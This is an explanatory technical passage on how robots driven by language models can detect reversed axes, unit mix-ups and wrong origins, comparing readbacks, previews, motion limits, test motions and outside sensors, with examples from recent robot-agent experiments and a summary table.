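The robot has to tell the speaker how it interpreted the instruction to find a wrong label. A full readback includes everything the instruction left out, as in "I'll move the cup 10 cm toward your left from where it is now." A readback like this to the controller could have caught the Korean Air first officer's mistake.

The software should build the readback from the final target instead of the original words. If a model interprets "ten inches" correctly but sends 10 to a function that expects metres, only a readback of the target will show the error, as "10 metres" instead of "ten inches".

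Even a readback of the target can miss a frame error. If the software converts the speaker's left with a wrong rotation, then describes the target using the inverse of that rotation, the two errors cancel, and the robot announces "toward your left" while preparing to move right. The crew of Air Canada 143 had the same problem when they checked their fuel using the same wrong conversion factor, 1.77. Naming a landmark, such as the window, avoids this if somebody has separately recorded its position in the base frame.

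A preview shows the cup's planned position on a picture of the table, so the speaker can see an error in the frame, unit or zero point without interpreting any words. But a preview can hide a calibration error. If somebody has knocked the camera since it was calibrated, and the robot uses the outdated transform both to locate the cup and to draw the preview, the planned position can look right in the picture while the arm goes somewhere else. Drawing the gripper's calculated position on the same picture helps reveal the error, because the drawing will not line up with the real gripper.

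Software can inspect a planned motion too. In *RoboCritics* (2026), GPT-4o writes a robot program, and separate checks examine the resulting motion for collisions, excessive joint speeds and places where the robot could pinch someone. GPT-4o can then revise the program before the real robot runs it. These checks help prevent injuries, but they would not catch a robot moving a cup to the wrong side of a clear table.

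### Limits and test motions

Limits on plausible values catch the largest errors. If the cup has to stay on the 90 cm table, the robot can rule out only one of the eight readings, the one that ends at +0.454 m.

When a motion command exceeds the limit, the software in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) reduces it to the maximum. This prevents violent movements, but it can make an absurd error look plausible. If the limit is 0.5 m and a model sends 10 for a 10 cm movement when the software expects metres, the arm moves half a metre. Rejecting the command would stop the arm and reveal the mistake.

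A small test motion can confirm the direction of an axis. The robot moves its empty gripper 2 cm along y, and a camera or a person measures the result. If d is the commanded motion and m the measured one, then

cos φ = (d · m) / (|d| |m|)

scale = |m| / |d|

An angle φ near 180 degrees means the axis is reversed, and a scale near 2.54 suggests the robot read centimetres as inches. If the measurement is accurate to about 2 mm, a 2 cm motion is long enough to detect either error. It is too short to reveal a 5-degree frame error, which would shift the gripper sideways by only 1.7 mm. The robot should check its limits before the test, because it will try to move 2 m if it reads centimetres as metres.

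Each test motion checks only one axis, so a programmer who has reversed the sign of y to fix "left" also needs to test x. A test motion also cannot reveal a wrong origin, because the offset between two frames does not affect displacement. To check the origin, the robot has to move to a marked point with a measured position.

People also use test motions. In the game described at the start, Blue took a test step to the right, but this did not prevent a misunderstanding over the next "left".

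### Measuring what happened

After each move, Yuan and colleagues' software gives the agent new pictures and reports how far the gripper is from its target and why it stopped. The agent can use the numbers to tell a blocked arm from a small miss, but not to detect a reversed axis, because the software measures the gripper and the target in the same frame. If the target is on the wrong side of the table and the arm reaches it exactly, the reported error is zero.

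An independent measurement should therefore not rely on the transform it is meant to check. Yuan and colleagues' system partly does this by locating objects from two or more camera views. The agent marks the same feature in each picture, and the software rejects the position if the lines of sight do not meet closely enough. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model on this measure, had 31.5% of its attempts rejected for this reason. This check can reveal a wrongly marked point or one badly calibrated camera, but it would miss an error in the transform that all the cameras share.

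The system has two other safeguards. It stores each picture with the camera's calibration and the robot's position at that moment, so that a wrist camera's later movement does not shift the target. It also gives each command an ID and rejects duplicates. Otherwise, if a reply were lost, the agent could resend "move by 10 cm" and shift the cup 20 cm. Yuan and colleagues did not test these safeguards separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the system's results.

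Kumar's experiment shows how repeated measurements can reveal the cause of a frame error. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote a program to stack one cube on another in simulation, watched the result and rewrote the program after each failure. The early versions all failed, even after several changes to how the arm moved. The agent then noticed that the placement was consistently off by 5 to 8 cm, too much for the arm's movement settings to explain. It found a reversed y sign in the conversion from image to position and a mismatch between two conventions for camera axes. Fixing both reduced the location errors to 1.4 and 1.9 cm and raised the success rate from 0% to 45%. The next version reached 70%.

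The agent had lifted a single cube despite the same bugs, because that task allowed larger errors. A robot can therefore pass an easy test even when its axes are wrong. Another agent, Codex with GPT-5.3, solved none of Kumar's three tasks, so this kind of diagnosis also depends on the model.

The table compares the checks for errors that can occur with the cup. "Outside sensor" means comparing the measured motion with the motion the agent intended.

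| Error | Type checker | Readback or preview | Limits | Test motion | Outside sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong person's left | no | yes | rarely | only if the speaker watches | no |
| speaker meant inches, agent assumed centimetres | no | yes | rarely | no | no |
| counted from the wrong place | no | yes, if it shows the endpoint | rarely | no | no |
| centimetres sent to a function that expects metres | if it separates the two | yes, if built from the final target | usually | yes, with limits in place | yes |
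| axis reversed in the code | often, if every frame has a label | not if it reuses the faulty conversion | rarely | yes | yes |
| camera knocked after calibration | no | preview only, if it also shows the gripper | rarely | if the camera turned far enough | yes |
| "move by" command carried out twice | no | no | rarely | no | yes |

For the first three errors, the robot does exactly what the agent intended, so even a perfect measurement of the motion would not reveal them. Only the speaker can correct them, so a readback or preview is worth the delay when a wrong move would have serious consequences.
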